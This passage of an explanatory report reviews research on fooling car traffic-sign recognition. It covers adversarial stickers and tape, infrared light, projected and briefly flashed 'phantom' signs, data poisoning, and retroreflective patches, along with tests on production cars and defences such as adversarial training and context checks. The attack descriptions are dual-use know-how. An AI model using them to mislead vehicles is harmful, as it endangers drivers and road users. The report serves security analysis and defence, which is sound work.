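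They tested the ring on Chinese signs and four networks. In digital pictures, it caused misreadings in 80% to 92% of cases, depending on the network. They then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The network for which they had designed the rings misread 78.3% of these photographs, and the other three misread 43% to 52%.

A sign on A4 paper is at most 21 cm wide, so at 1.5 metres it looks as large as a 60 cm road sign at about 4.3 metres. The success rate already fell with distance within this short range, and the thin ring would occupy very few pixels at 20 or 30 metres. The attack was also untargeted. To show that the ring is inconspicuous, Ji and colleagues measured how similar the pictures were before and after the change, but they did not ask people whether they noticed it.

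### What the driver can still read

A driver who looks at a sign altered with an edge ring or infrared light still reads the correct limit, so they have a correct source if the car only informs them. This protection is far from complete, because some drivers in the Munich simulator looked at the missed sign and did nothing.

The two alterations also give the driver different clues. Stickers may make a driver suspect a problem with the sign, and hence with the car's reading of it. Infrared light is invisible to the driver, who sees an undamaged 30 sign and a display showing 80, and may look for an innocent explanation, such as a newer map.

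If someone carefully repaints a 30 as an 80, both the driver and the camera read 80. The classifier reads the sign just as a person would, so this isn't an adversarial example, and better training would not help. The display makes the deception more convincing because it appears to confirm the false limit. The car's map may still contain the correct limit, but under the EU principle, the number on the sign takes precedence. To notice the change, a driver would have to know the road or find the limit implausible.

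Many real alterations probably fall between these extremes. Bars across the 35 on a speed limit sign may leave it legible to a driver who has time to look but not to one who glances at it in the rain. An experiment that reports only the network's errors cannot show how much the sign would still help the driver.

### An error planted in training

In data poisoning, the attacker influences training so that the network will react to an alteration chosen in advance, whereas an adversarial example is an alteration designed to fool an existing network. In BSI's example, the network learns to associate a yellow sticky note with the wrong label, because training adjusts the weights to match the pictures' labels even when those are wrong.

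The attacker can then use an ordinary sticky note on the road instead of a carefully calculated pattern. The note can leave the number fully visible, so the driver can still read it correctly from the sign. The note could affect every car that uses that network, and inspectors would have little reason to suspect it.

The difficult part is gaining access before the supplier finishes training, either to add or relabel training pictures or to tamper with a ready-made network that the supplier uses as a starting point. According to BSI, such attacks are more likely when the data or pre-trained models come from external sources. A stranger at the roadside cannot do this, but an employee, a labelling contractor or the publisher of a dataset might. BSI's example illustrates the mechanism and is not a report of an attack on a car.

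### Wear, dirt and graffiti

Rust, dirt and ordinary graffiti can also make a classifier fail, but they are not designed to. Two of the infrared studies roughly compared designed interference with undesigned interference. Zimmer and colleagues lit the sign with a plain infrared spot and checked that the network still read it correctly. Kühr and colleagues left their rotating strip in front of the sign with the LEDs off, and the networks made hardly any mistakes. In both studies, the designed pattern caused the errors, not merely the presence of light or an obstruction.

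Randomly placed patterns can also fool a classifier. When Zimmer and colleagues simulated infrared patterns in very dim light, their optimised designs succeeded in 90.6% of cases on average, and randomly placed squares succeeded about half as often. This result does not apply directly to paint or mud, which look different from infrared light to a camera, but it suggests that a weakly protected network may also fail on accidental marks.

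Natural damage probably causes more errors than designed patterns do, because so many signs are damaged. It also tends to make a sign harder to read for both the driver and the camera. A designed pattern can leave the number legible to the driver and still make the classifier misread it in a way the attacker chose, and the attacker can put copies on many signs.

Stickers meant to deceive the classifier may be hard to tell from ordinary graffiti by looking. Eykholt and colleagues designed theirs to resemble graffiti, which most people expect on signs and ignore. A road worker who cleans graffiti off a sign would remove such stickers too, without needing to know what they were for.

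## How false signs put a wrong limit on the display

A system can read a sign correctly and still show the driver a limit that does not apply. If someone puts up a genuine 80 sign in a street where the limit is 30, the software correctly classifies it as "speed limit 80" but then wrongly treats it as valid. A speed limit sign has legal force because the responsible authority ordered the limit, and the camera image does not show whether the authority ordered it.

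Drivers notice some ways of putting a false sign in front of a camera far more easily than others.

| False sign | What the driver sees outside |
|---|---|
| Fake or moved metal sign | An ordinary sign in an ordinary place |
| Sign projected on a wall or road | A glowing picture of a sign in an odd place |
| Sign shown briefly on an electronic billboard | An advertisement, perhaps with a flicker |
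| Printed pattern that the camera takes for a sign | A picture or logo that most people would not call a sign |

A fake metal sign takes the least skill and deceives the most people, including drivers whose cars have no camera. The display will seem to confirm it, as it would a carefully repainted sign. Projected and billboard signs are also accurate pictures of real signs, but few drivers would obey a sign projected onto a house. The printed pattern is the only one of these methods that depends on the network making a mistake.

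### A 90 sign on the side of a building

In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested projected signs on the Mobileye 630 PRO, a device that adds driver assistance to an existing car. It has a camera on the windscreen and a small display in front of the driver. The device recognises signs and gives alerts but cannot brake, steer or accelerate, so its sign recognition only informs the driver. The researchers placed a projector 2.5 metres from a white screen and drove a Renault Captur fitted with the device towards the screen at about 25 km/h. They varied one property of the projected sign at a time.

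| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Diameter | No detection below 16 cm; larger signs detected from about 5 to 16 metres away |
| Colour | Every colour scheme accepted, including black and white |
| Shape | All seven wrong shapes rejected, including a triangle and a star |
| Time of day | Worked at all hours, best in the evening and at night |
| Exposure time | 100 milliseconds was enough; shorter times failed |

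The team also projected 21 numbers that they said are not used on real speed limit signs. The device ignored 15 of them, although the team concluded that such signs mislead the system. Of the other six, it showed 5 unchanged, 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. The conversions are more troubling than the overall rate because they turn an absurd number into a believable one. A filter that removes non-existent limits from the display, as Thatcham's engineer recommends, would not catch an 88 that the classifier has already misread as 80.

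In *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues describe a more realistic trial, in which a drone projected a 90 km/h sign onto a building as the Renault drove along a street with a 30 km/h limit. The device reported a limit of 90 km/h. This single demonstration shows that the method can work on a moving car, but it doesn't establish how often it succeeds.

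Mobileye did not regard this as a vulnerability. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* paraphrases its executives as saying on a call that the system saw an image of a street sign and accepted it. They reserved the word "spoofing" for inputs that a person would not recognise as an attack. The reporter objected that no human driver would have accepted the projected sign as legitimate. The company is right that the classifier identified the sign correctly, but the display still showed the driver a limit three times the legal one.

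The executives also said this level of recognition would be good enough for partly automated cars, where conflicting inputs such as satellite positioning would limit the damage. A display that relies on a camera alone has no such second source. Even a car with a map may show the false number, because software that cannot tell a real sign from a projected one cannot reliably give only real signs precedence over the map.

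BSI draws the opposite conclusion from Mobileye's. It says AI systems need contextual information because optical sensors identify signs on walls and billboards just as they identify metal ones. People effortlessly use such context, which includes the post, the sign's position beside the road, the type of road and the limits that usually apply there. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) tested whether the Mobileye device used context by projecting signs onto the leaves of a tree, and the device accepted them. EU type approval gives manufacturers little reason to do better, since testers may leave very lifelike false signs out of the result.

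### An eighth of a second on a billboard

People can easily see a projected sign that stays on a wall. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, a study of advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) shortened the exposure so that drivers would be less likely to notice the sign. They use the term "phantom" for a flat image that such a system treats as a real object. They hid phantom road signs in advertisements on a digital billboard, showing each for a fraction of a second. A Mobileye device issued false notifications to the driver, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road for a phantom stop sign.

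Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives exposure times of 0.42 seconds to deceive the Tesla reliably and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye device. The table converts these times, and the 0.1 seconds from the earlier projector tests, into the number of pictures a camera takes at 30 a second and the distance a car covers at 50 km/h.

| Test | Exposure | Pictures | Distance |
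|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye, projector tests of 2019 | 0.100 s | 3 | 1.4 m |
| Mobileye, 2020 | 0.125 s | About 4 | 1.7 m |
| Tesla Model X, 2020 | 0.42 s | About 13 | 5.8 m |

Comparing several pictures before accepting a sign therefore offers little protection if three or four are enough. The Tesla's longer time may mean that its software required more evidence. According to the project's website, a stop sign shown for only 0.125 seconds stopped the Tesla. This is compatible with the 0.42 seconds if shorter exposures work only some of the time.

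These figures are for hardware from 2020 or earlier, and newer systems may respond differently. Manufacturers could make their systems see a sign for longer before accepting it, because the EU rules require recognition only for signs that stay in clear view for at least a second.

A false sign flashed on a billboard is harder for the driver to notice than one on a wall. It appears for an eighth of a second, which is long enough to see only if the driver is looking at that part of the billboard at that moment. Most drivers would notice only that the number on the display had changed. If they looked back for the sign, they would see only an advertisement and could reasonably assume that they had missed a real sign or that the map had supplied the new limit.

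On their website, Nassi and colleagues write that phantoms are not bugs and that programmers cannot remove them by adding an "if" statement. They attribute the problem to models that were not trained to distinguish real objects from fake ones. This is consistent with the classifier working correctly, because recognising a sign's type and judging whether it is real are separate tasks.

### Lottery numbers and a false 5 km/h sign

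Later studies produced false readings from ordinary print, without a projector or a screen. In the 2022 study, Nassi and colleagues took a lottery advertisement whose winning numbers looked like speed limit signs. They changed one number from 35 to 30, because the Mobileye device recognises 30 signs but not 35 signs. They attached the printed advertisement to the back of a car, to imitate an advertisement on a bus, and followed the car around a closed car park in the Renault.

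The device read the altered number as a 30 km/h limit. It also read a 50 that was already in the original advertisement as a 50 km/h limit. The team presents the study as an attack in which someone breaks into a printing company's computers, but the second misreading makes the break-in look unnecessary, since a graphic designer could cause the same error by accident.

The lottery numbers still look like numbers in circles to a person. The patterns that Ma and colleagues made with an image generator look even less like signs. Of 121 people who judged the pictures, 21% thought they contained a real sign of the type in question, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might find them odd without connecting them with the speed limit.

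Ma and colleagues tested printed patterns on two production cars on a sunny afternoon, with the patterns either straight ahead or to the side. They drove each car past ten times per arrangement while an observer in the back seat watched the screens. The attack worked in 97% of passes, making the cars display either a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign. The team cleared the sign memory after every pass so that a stored detection could not count as a new success. In normal use, that memory helps the attacker because a single detection may be enough to keep the false sign on the display.

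A 97% success rate on cars from major brands is the strongest evidence that false signs are still a problem for current vehicles. But few drivers would believe a limit of 5 km/h on an open road, and neither of the two signs would have raised the perceived limit. Testing a false 80 sign in a 50 zone would cover the more dangerous case.

*Synthesizing and Deploying 2D Image Spoofing Attacks Against Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Cheng, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, presents ways to generate data for studying flat-image attacks on single-camera systems. The 2026 review *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* still lists wrong speed limits on electronic displays among the threats.

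### Stickers, slip roads and forgotten signs

A car can pick up a limit that does not apply to it without anyone intending harm. Some countries require lorries or coaches to show their own maximum speed on the back, often as a number in a circle. A car behind a lorry with an 80 sticker may have that number in view for ten minutes, far longer than any roadside sign. A camera on the main road can also read a sign meant for a slip road, and a crew may leave a 60 sign behind when roadworks end.

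| Harmless cause | Evidence from products on sale |
|---|---|
| Number on another vehicle | Kia's manual warns of signs attached to other vehicles |
| Sign for a slip road | Kia's manual warns of signs between the main road and an exit |
| Sign left after roadworks | No test found |
| Number in an advertisement | Mobileye device read a lottery number as a 50 limit |
| Company logo | Tesla took a Burger King sign for a stop sign |

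The evidence varies in strength. A warning in a manual shows that the manufacturer expects the error, but not how often it happens. The lottery advertisement caused a documented misreading, though only in a car park. It also makes errors from lorry stickers more plausible, because the device accepted a number on the back of a moving car. In the Burger King case, which Nassi and colleagues cite, the error affected more than the display, and the Tesla slowed to a stop. A search in December 2026 found no test that measured how often production cars pick up lorry stickers, slip-road signs or forgotten roadworks signs.

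Unlike the others, the forgotten roadworks sign was once valid and, depending on the country's rules, may still be. The camera cannot detect whether it still applies, and many drivers could not tell either. But an attentive driver knows the display is wrong when it shows a number from a lorry sticker or a lottery advert.

### Too low is noisy, too high is silent

Suppose a false limit of 30 appears on the display of a car travelling legally at 90. If the car has only a display, the driver sees an implausible limit and probably ignores it. If it also has an ISA warning, the driver may look down at the display, search for a sign or slow down needlessly, but at least knows that something needs checking.

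A false 90 in a 30 zone produces no such signal. If the driver is doing 50, a correct ISA warning would already be flashing, and the false limit would end it. A simple display gives no speed warning, so the harm there depends on whether the driver believes the number.

The position of the false sign determines how long the error lasts. If it comes just before a genuine sign, the camera soon reads the correct limit. A false sign just after a genuine one replaces the correct limit on the display, and the error may last until the next sign. With 500 metres between signs, it could last 36 seconds at 50 km/h. An attacker can choose the worst position, whereas slip-road signs and advertisements are placed for other reasons.

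### Who would gain

In 2019, Nassi and colleagues suggested that an attacker might want to harm or manipulate a particular victim, or to cause chaos across an area. Their 2022 study adds causing traffic jams and diverting traffic onto certain roads. A display that only informs the driver is of little use for these aims. Someone who wants a particular car to crash cannot rely on showing a wrong speed limit, because the driver may not look at it, believe it or act on it. A resident who wants slower traffic would do better with a fake metal sign, which works on every driver.

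An attacker who does not care which driver reacts is more likely to succeed. Suppose 20,000 cars a day pass a compromised billboard, a tenth of them display the false limit, and one in a hundred of those drivers follows it. Then 20 drivers a day follow the false limit. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a billboard poses a larger risk than a drone that follows one car. A prankster or someone who wants to embarrass a manufacturer might need only a video of the display showing the wrong limit.

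Even someone with a weak motive might attempt an attack that is cheap and unlikely to be discovered. The *Phantom of the ADAS* website puts the equipment at a few hundred dollars and says that the attack leaves no evidence at the scene. In January 2020, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote that nobody had yet encountered attacks of this kind outside research, and suggested that the risk of exposure had deterred attackers. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a driver who sees a false limit of 90 for half a minute will probably blame the car, and the EU rules don't require a log that could prove otherwise.

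Attackers have a stronger motive when the same reading controls the car. A false stop sign made the Tesla brake without any decision by the driver, so an attacker could expect a physical effect from nearly every vulnerable car. On a display, lorry stickers and badly placed signs probably cause more false limits than attackers do, and because of them manufacturers have a reason to check a sign's context even if nobody ever projects a false one.

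## What attacks achieve against cars on sale

Researchers have made production cars miss or misread speed limit signs, but the results depend heavily on the car, the light and the kind of attack. In the broadest test so far, stickers designed to hide a speed limit sign failed on every car in bright sunlight. In a later test, reflective patches, which work in headlights, made two other cars miss a 30 km/h sign in most runs.

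### One car at a time

The earliest tests each covered a single system. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes a transfer attack by engineers at the car supplier Harman. They designed speed limit signs with grey smudges that made their own network read a different limit, and hoped that the car's unknown software would make the same mistake. To avoid printing hundreds of useless signs, they first showed about 1,500 designs on a television and photographed them from various angles. They kept about 100 that a second network misread in more than 90% of views, then chose by hand which of these to print.

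The team put the signs around a test track in Israel and drove an unnamed car past them at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. Some froze the recognition system for about a minute. The team counted a freeze as a successful attack and no reaction as a failed one, although a driver would keep seeing the previous limit if the car didn't react. The 40% applies only to signs that had passed two rounds of selection, so a random design would do much worse. But an attacker can make the same selection at home and needs only one sign that works.

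The best-known test is in McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The security company's researchers started with four stickers on a 35 mph sign and removed them one at a time. They eventually needed only one piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3. With the tape on the sign, two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X with an older Mobileye camera, read it as 85 mph and showed the driver 85.

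The car accelerated only if the driver then double-tapped the cruise control lever, which set the cruising speed to the limit it had read. Without the double tap, the tape changed only a number on the display. The researchers braked well before the car reached 85. McAfee found this behaviour only in the first version of that cruise control. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) reports that the company did not consider the issue a serious risk to motorists.

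*The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports Mobileye's reply that the altered sign could fool people too, and that its system was meant to assist a driver. The first point is partly fair, because the tape changes the shape of the digit. But McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it, which suggests they still read it as 35.

A 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee's testing of it was very limited. The newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read signs at all. That protection had ended by October 2020, when *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs* (Loveday, 2020) described how a British YouTube channel changed the speed limit a Model 3 detected by showing it fake signs. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye had told McAfee of any plan to fix the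 older cars, and many vehicles still had the vulnerable camera.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Finding one car vulnerable is little evidence about the rest. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, mostly by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, reports tests on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, the team reveals only that the four were among these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

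The team chose three published hiding attacks, each of which had already worked on research networks it was not designed on. The first, RP2, is the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. The second, SIB, comes from the 2019 paper *Seeing isn't Believing*. The third, FTE, comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which assumes an attacker who can alter the sign but knows nothing about the car's software. FTE had also worked against one unnamed production car.

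RP2, FTE and SIB had no public code, so the Irvine team rebuilt them. On research networks, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB did better (84.5% against 60.5%). Flaws in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

An attacker who cannot inspect a car's network has to design the stickers on a substitute, called a surrogate model. The team used YOLOv5, which finds and classifies signs in one step, and Faster R-CNN, which does so in two. Running three attacks on each surrogate gave six sets of stickers for each sign. One car recognised only STOP signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five pairs of car and sign. With six sets of stickers for each pair, there were 30 combinations.

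| Car | Sign | Remembers a sign after it disappears | Sticker sets that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | STOP | No | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | STOP | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The tests took place on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. The team drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times per combination. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a STOP sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. Without stickers, every car displayed its signs every time.

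Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, each in all three runs. They were RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5, both against the second car's recognition of STOP signs. None of the 18 speed limit combinations worked, including those tested on the same car.

In the original papers, the attacks had an average reported success rate of 51.6% when transferred from one research network to another. Their ranking did not carry over to the cars either. FTE, which had the highest rate at 89.8%, never worked on the cars, while RP2, which had the lowest at 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. An attacker therefore cannot use published results to choose the best stickers for a car and has to test them on that car model.

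### A sign remembered for a minute

Part of the gap probably comes from spatial memorisation, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position. The Irvine team discovered it by showing a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hiding the sign, waiting 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then driving the car past the empty spot.

Three of the four cars still had the sign stored in every run and after every waiting time. When they passed the spot, they displayed a speed limit although no sign was there. For the STOP sign, the second car kept the symbol on the display during the wait and cleared it only after passing the spot. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from one image to the next, typically discards it within three seconds.

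Because of this memory, hiding a sign for most of the approach may achieve nothing. The slides for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* give an example. Suppose an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, so its success rate averaged over the camera's pictures is 50%. If the attack hides a real sign, it always fails, because the car reads and stores the sign in the first half and displays it correctly. If the attack makes a false sign appear, it always succeeds, because the car stores the false sign in the second half.

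Memory cannot fully explain these results, because the first car had none and still resisted all six sets of stickers. The second car used memory for both kinds of sign, but the stickers worked only on the STOP sign, which it missed twice. The cars' networks may differ too much from the surrogates, or the manufacturers may have tuned them differently for each kind of sign. The Irvine team could not inspect the software to check.

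### Every chance or only one

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and it stores each detection in memory. Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds at any one chance. A hiding attack has to succeed all ten times, so it works with probability p¹⁰. An appearing attack has to succeed only once, so it works with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. The table shows illustrative values, not measurements.

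| Success at each chance | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost always |

In practice, the outcomes are not independent, because successive pictures show the same sticker in the same light. If all ten pictures always had the same outcome, both attacks would succeed 50% of the time in the middle row. The true figures lie between these two cases, and appearing attacks keep their advantage unless the outcomes are always identical.

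The Irvine team's own metrics, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing, use the same reasoning with measured success rates. They divide the approach into n stretches and measure the share of pictures in which the attack works on each, written here as h₁ to h_n for hiding and a₁ to a_n for appearing:

SysHA = (h₁ · h₂ · … · h_n)^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) · … · (1 − a_n)]^(m/n)

Here m = d / (v · t) is the number of chances the car has to store the sign, where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time in which it can store a detection.

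When the attacker knows the network, RP2 had success rates of 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% over the six stretches from 0 to 30 metres. These average 56.8%, but their product is 0.65%. If a car travels at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) and needs half a second to store a sign, the number of half-second periods in the 30 metres, m, is 30 / (11.2 × 0.5) = 5.4. The estimated success rate is then 0.0065 to the power of 5.4/6, or about 1%.

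The result is sensitive to t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The memory test established only that one second is enough. With t at one second and a speed of 35 mph, the same measurements give about 20%. The team averaged over three speeds and values of t from 0.05 to 1 second, which produced these estimates for STOP signs:

| Hiding attack | Pictures in which it worked, known network | SysHA, known network | Pictures in which it worked, six other networks | SysHA, six other networks |
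|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 and FTE have higher estimated success rates on networks they were not designed for. Each estimate multiplies the success rates at different distances, so one low rate can make the whole estimate low. FTE hid the sign from the network it was designed for in 88.9% of pictures in the last 5 metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where a car would almost certainly have read it. Its results on the other networks were more even.

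SIB's appearing attack had an estimated success rate against the whole system of 87.6% on the known network and 64.2% on the others, although on the known network it worked in only about a third as many pictures as the hiding version. Refinements also matter less for appearing attacks. One design raised RP2's success rate per picture by 22 percentage points, but raised its estimated success rate against the whole system only from 98.2% to 100%.

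The team tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, not these appearing attacks. A UC Irvine press release (2025) gives a stronger impression. It describes stickers on stop or speed limit signs that confuse self-driving vehicles, and quotes the lead author, Ningfei Wang, as saying that the memory makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The calculation supports the quotation, but the speed limit attacks all failed, and the cars were ordinary models with a driver, not self-driving vehicles.

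Neither metric covers the attack that matters most for a speed display, which is to make the car read one limit as another, as McAfee's tape did. Such an attack has to work close to the sign if the car replaces earlier readings with later ones, or at a distance if the car keeps its first reading. The larger infrared strip of Kühr and colleagues rarely worked close up, so it would suit only a car that keeps its first reading. The Irvine team left this question to a later study.

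### Three runs at walking pace

Three runs per combination are too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time. One that succeeds half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The overall result for speed limits is firmer, because all 54 runs failed, which would be extremely unlikely if most of the 18 combinations worked half the time. More runs would have been difficult, because changing the signs and driving back already took more than two hours per car, and the light would have changed during a longer session.

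The low speed is a more serious limitation, because it gives the camera more time to read the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If storing a sign takes one second, the slow car has 22 chances and the fast one has 3. An attack that defeats each chance independently 80% of the time would then succeed in 0.7% of slow approaches (0.8²²) and 51% of fast ones (0.8³). The failed attacks on the car park roof may therefore understate how well the same stickers would work on a street. Morgulis and colleagues drove at ordinary speeds and had more success, though with different signs and an older car.

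The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high, because it counts all sales of the five listed brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four. If the untested brand is Toyota, the largest of the five, the share falls to about 19%, even assuming that every model of a brand uses the same software.

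The signs stood on a roof where no map would show them, so the cars cannot have used map data to correct their readings. The team also found no evidence that the tested brands combine camera and map data in the United States. A European car that does combine them might respond differently to a hidden sign, for instance by showing the speed limit from its map.

### Reflective patches and false signs

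*Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, November 2025) reported the first clearly successful attack on speed limit recognition in recent, named car models. The attack used patches of retroreflective film, the material that makes road signs reflect headlights back at the car. A white patch on a white part of the sign is inconspicuous by day, but in headlights it changes how the sign looks to the camera.

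Researchers drove a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note towards a Japanese 30 km/h sign at 5 km/h, 20 times each. The Yaris recognised the plain sign in 95% of runs and the patched one in 40%, while the Nissan recognised them in 90% and 25%. The team reports attack success rates of 60% and 75%, but these include a few misses that would have happened without the patches. The patches account for drops of 55 and 65 percentage points.

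In the examples shown, the Yaris kept displaying the previous limit of 50, and the Nissan displayed 60. Both are believable limits on a town street, unlike 85 on a 35 mph road. The result is more striking because the cars were driving so slowly that they had about 36 seconds to read the sign.

Tsuruoka and colleagues think the patches succeeded because the film sends light back towards the car from almost any angle, so the effect lasts throughout the approach. A hiding attack has to last that long to work against a car that remembers signs. In their drive towards a patched 65 mph sign, research networks failed in at least 96% of pictures at every distance from 15 to 50 metres. But the cars, signs and light all differed from those in the Irvine tests, so it is impossible to tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

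The patches stop working in strong daylight. On the 65 mph sign, they were over 90% effective at up to about 4,000 lux, a range that includes dusk, tunnels and many rainy days. The light on the car park roof was 25,000 to 30,000 lux. In a survey, people rated patched signs almost as natural as untouched ones and much more natural than signs with earlier stickers. This suggests that drivers might not notice the patches, but the survey did not test whether drivers could read the number at night.

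Ma and colleagues' test of false signs comes closest to checking the Irvine team's prediction about appearing attacks. Their printed patterns fooled two production cars in nearly every pass. This agrees with the prediction, but the patterns also worked in most individual pictures, so the cars' memory may have contributed little.

A display is also easier to deceive than an automated car because a late detection can still affect it. In their driving simulation, an older SIB pattern never made the car stop, because the car detected the false STOP sign only at short range, too late to react. A speed limit display normally shows the number only once the car has passed the sign, so a detection in the last few metres can be enough.

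Qi Alfred Chen of UC Irvine is an author of all three recent studies of production cars. Tests by a separate group would be useful, particularly because two of the studies withhold the names of the cars, though the shared authorship does not make the results doubtful.

### How simple the attacks are

Tests on production cars support the German audit team's "simple" rating for attacks on a sign assistant in two respects. Researchers have deceived several production systems, and an attacker needs only access to a roadside and some tape, film or printed paper.

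The rating is misleading about how well the attacks scale. Stickers that hid a STOP sign from one car every time did nothing to another, and the Irvine team found no stickers that hid a speed limit sign from any of its three cars in sunlight. No published method is known to make most passing cars miss a particular 30 sign by day. False signs are a better candidate because they worked on both cars in the only recent test, but two cars are too few to show that one pattern would work on most traffic. At night, reflective patches on a genuine sign may be enough to leave 50 on the display in a 30 zone, at least in a Yaris.

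## Defences and the risk of rejecting genuine temporary signs

Many defences against false signs may also reject genuine temporary signs, because these too are new, contradict the map and often stand in odd places. For example, a car could resist most false signs by ignoring every speed limit sign that is not on its map, but it would also ignore the 60 sign that a road crew put up an hour ago, and reading such signs is the main reason to have a camera.

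### Nine false signs stopped, about fifty genuine ones lost

Suppose cars pass 1,000 signs that are missing from the map, of which 990 are genuine and 10 are false. A filter that rejects 90% of the false signs and 5% of the genuine ones would reject 9 false signs (0.90 × 10) and about 50 genuine ones (0.05 × 990 = 49.5), so about 85% of the signs it rejects would be genuine.

| Rule for unmapped signs | False signs stopped | Genuine signs lost |
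|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 |
| Reject all | 10 of 10 | 990 of 990 |
| Filter that rejects 5% of genuine signs | 9 of 10 | About 50 of 990 |
| Filter that rejects 0.5% of genuine signs | 9 of 10 | About 5 of 990 |

These rates are invented, but they show how much the filter's value depends on the share of false signs. The 5% filter rejects more genuine signs than false ones unless false signs make up more than about 5% of all unmapped signs. Nobody has measured the real share. Deliberate attacks probably account for far less than 5%, though lorry stickers and slip-road signs add to the number of false signs.

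A strict filter could also prevent a manufacturer from getting type approval, because the EU test with unmapped signs allows no misses. If a filter rejects 5% of genuine signs at random, the car has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of failing a test with three signs.

### Training on altered signs

Manufacturers can train the classifier on altered signs as well as ordinary ones, a method known as adversarial training. For each training picture with label y, software searches within a set budget for the altered picture x′ that raises the network's error L the most. It then adjusts the weights w to reduce the error on that picture:

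min over w of the average of [max over x′ of L(w, x′, y)]

Adversarial training that uses ten PGD steps to find each altered image needs roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training. The trained network often loses some accuracy on ordinary signs, and it resists mainly the kinds of alteration used in training. Adversarial training doesn't help against a 90 sign projected onto a house, because "90" is the correct reading.

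The 2023 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* found that researchers had studied defences far less than attacks. Figures on how well a defence works also tend to come from either the team that proposed it or a team presenting an attack that beats it, and both have reasons to choose tests that favour their own work.

*Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a trained defence can perform much worse outdoors than in simulation. In the attack, an LED beside the sign flickers too fast for people to see. Many car cameras record a picture line by line, so the flicker appears as coloured stripes across the sign. A network trained on simulated pictures to detect these stripes caught every attack in simulated tests but only 73.8% in outdoor tests. A hand-written rule that detects the edges between stripes caught 95.9% outdoors, but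 also flagged 1.5% of undisturbed signs.

### Light, surface and surroundings

The projected-sign studies led Nassi and colleagues to propose GhostBusters, a committee of four small networks that uses only the camera to check whether a detected sign is real. One network is given the surroundings with the sign masked out and assesses whether a sign belongs there. Another detects surfaces such as bricks or leaves showing through the sign. A third checks brightness, since a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects. The fourth estimates depth from movement between pictures. A fifth network combines their results into a verdict.

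In the team's tests, the GhostBusters committee caught 99.4% of the projected signs without rejecting any genuine signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. The committee takes about a millisecond per sign on a powerful graphics card, so computing time is a minor concern.

The team also attacked its own defence with eight methods that use full knowledge of the networks. The committee withstood them better than any of its members alone, by an average margin of more than 50% in accuracy. An attacker has to fool several checks at once, and has little control over how a wall looks in the car's headlights. But the defence's designers ran these attacks themselves, and an outsider might find a better one.

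The zero false rejections may not hold at roadworks, because the training and test pictures of genuine signs came from night drives around city streets. A temporary sign may stand on a low frame in a closed lane or hang on the back of a works vehicle, positions that the first network has learned to treat as unusual for a sign. A variable message sign emits its own light, much like a projection. A manufacturer would need to test such a filter on both kinds of sign before using it.

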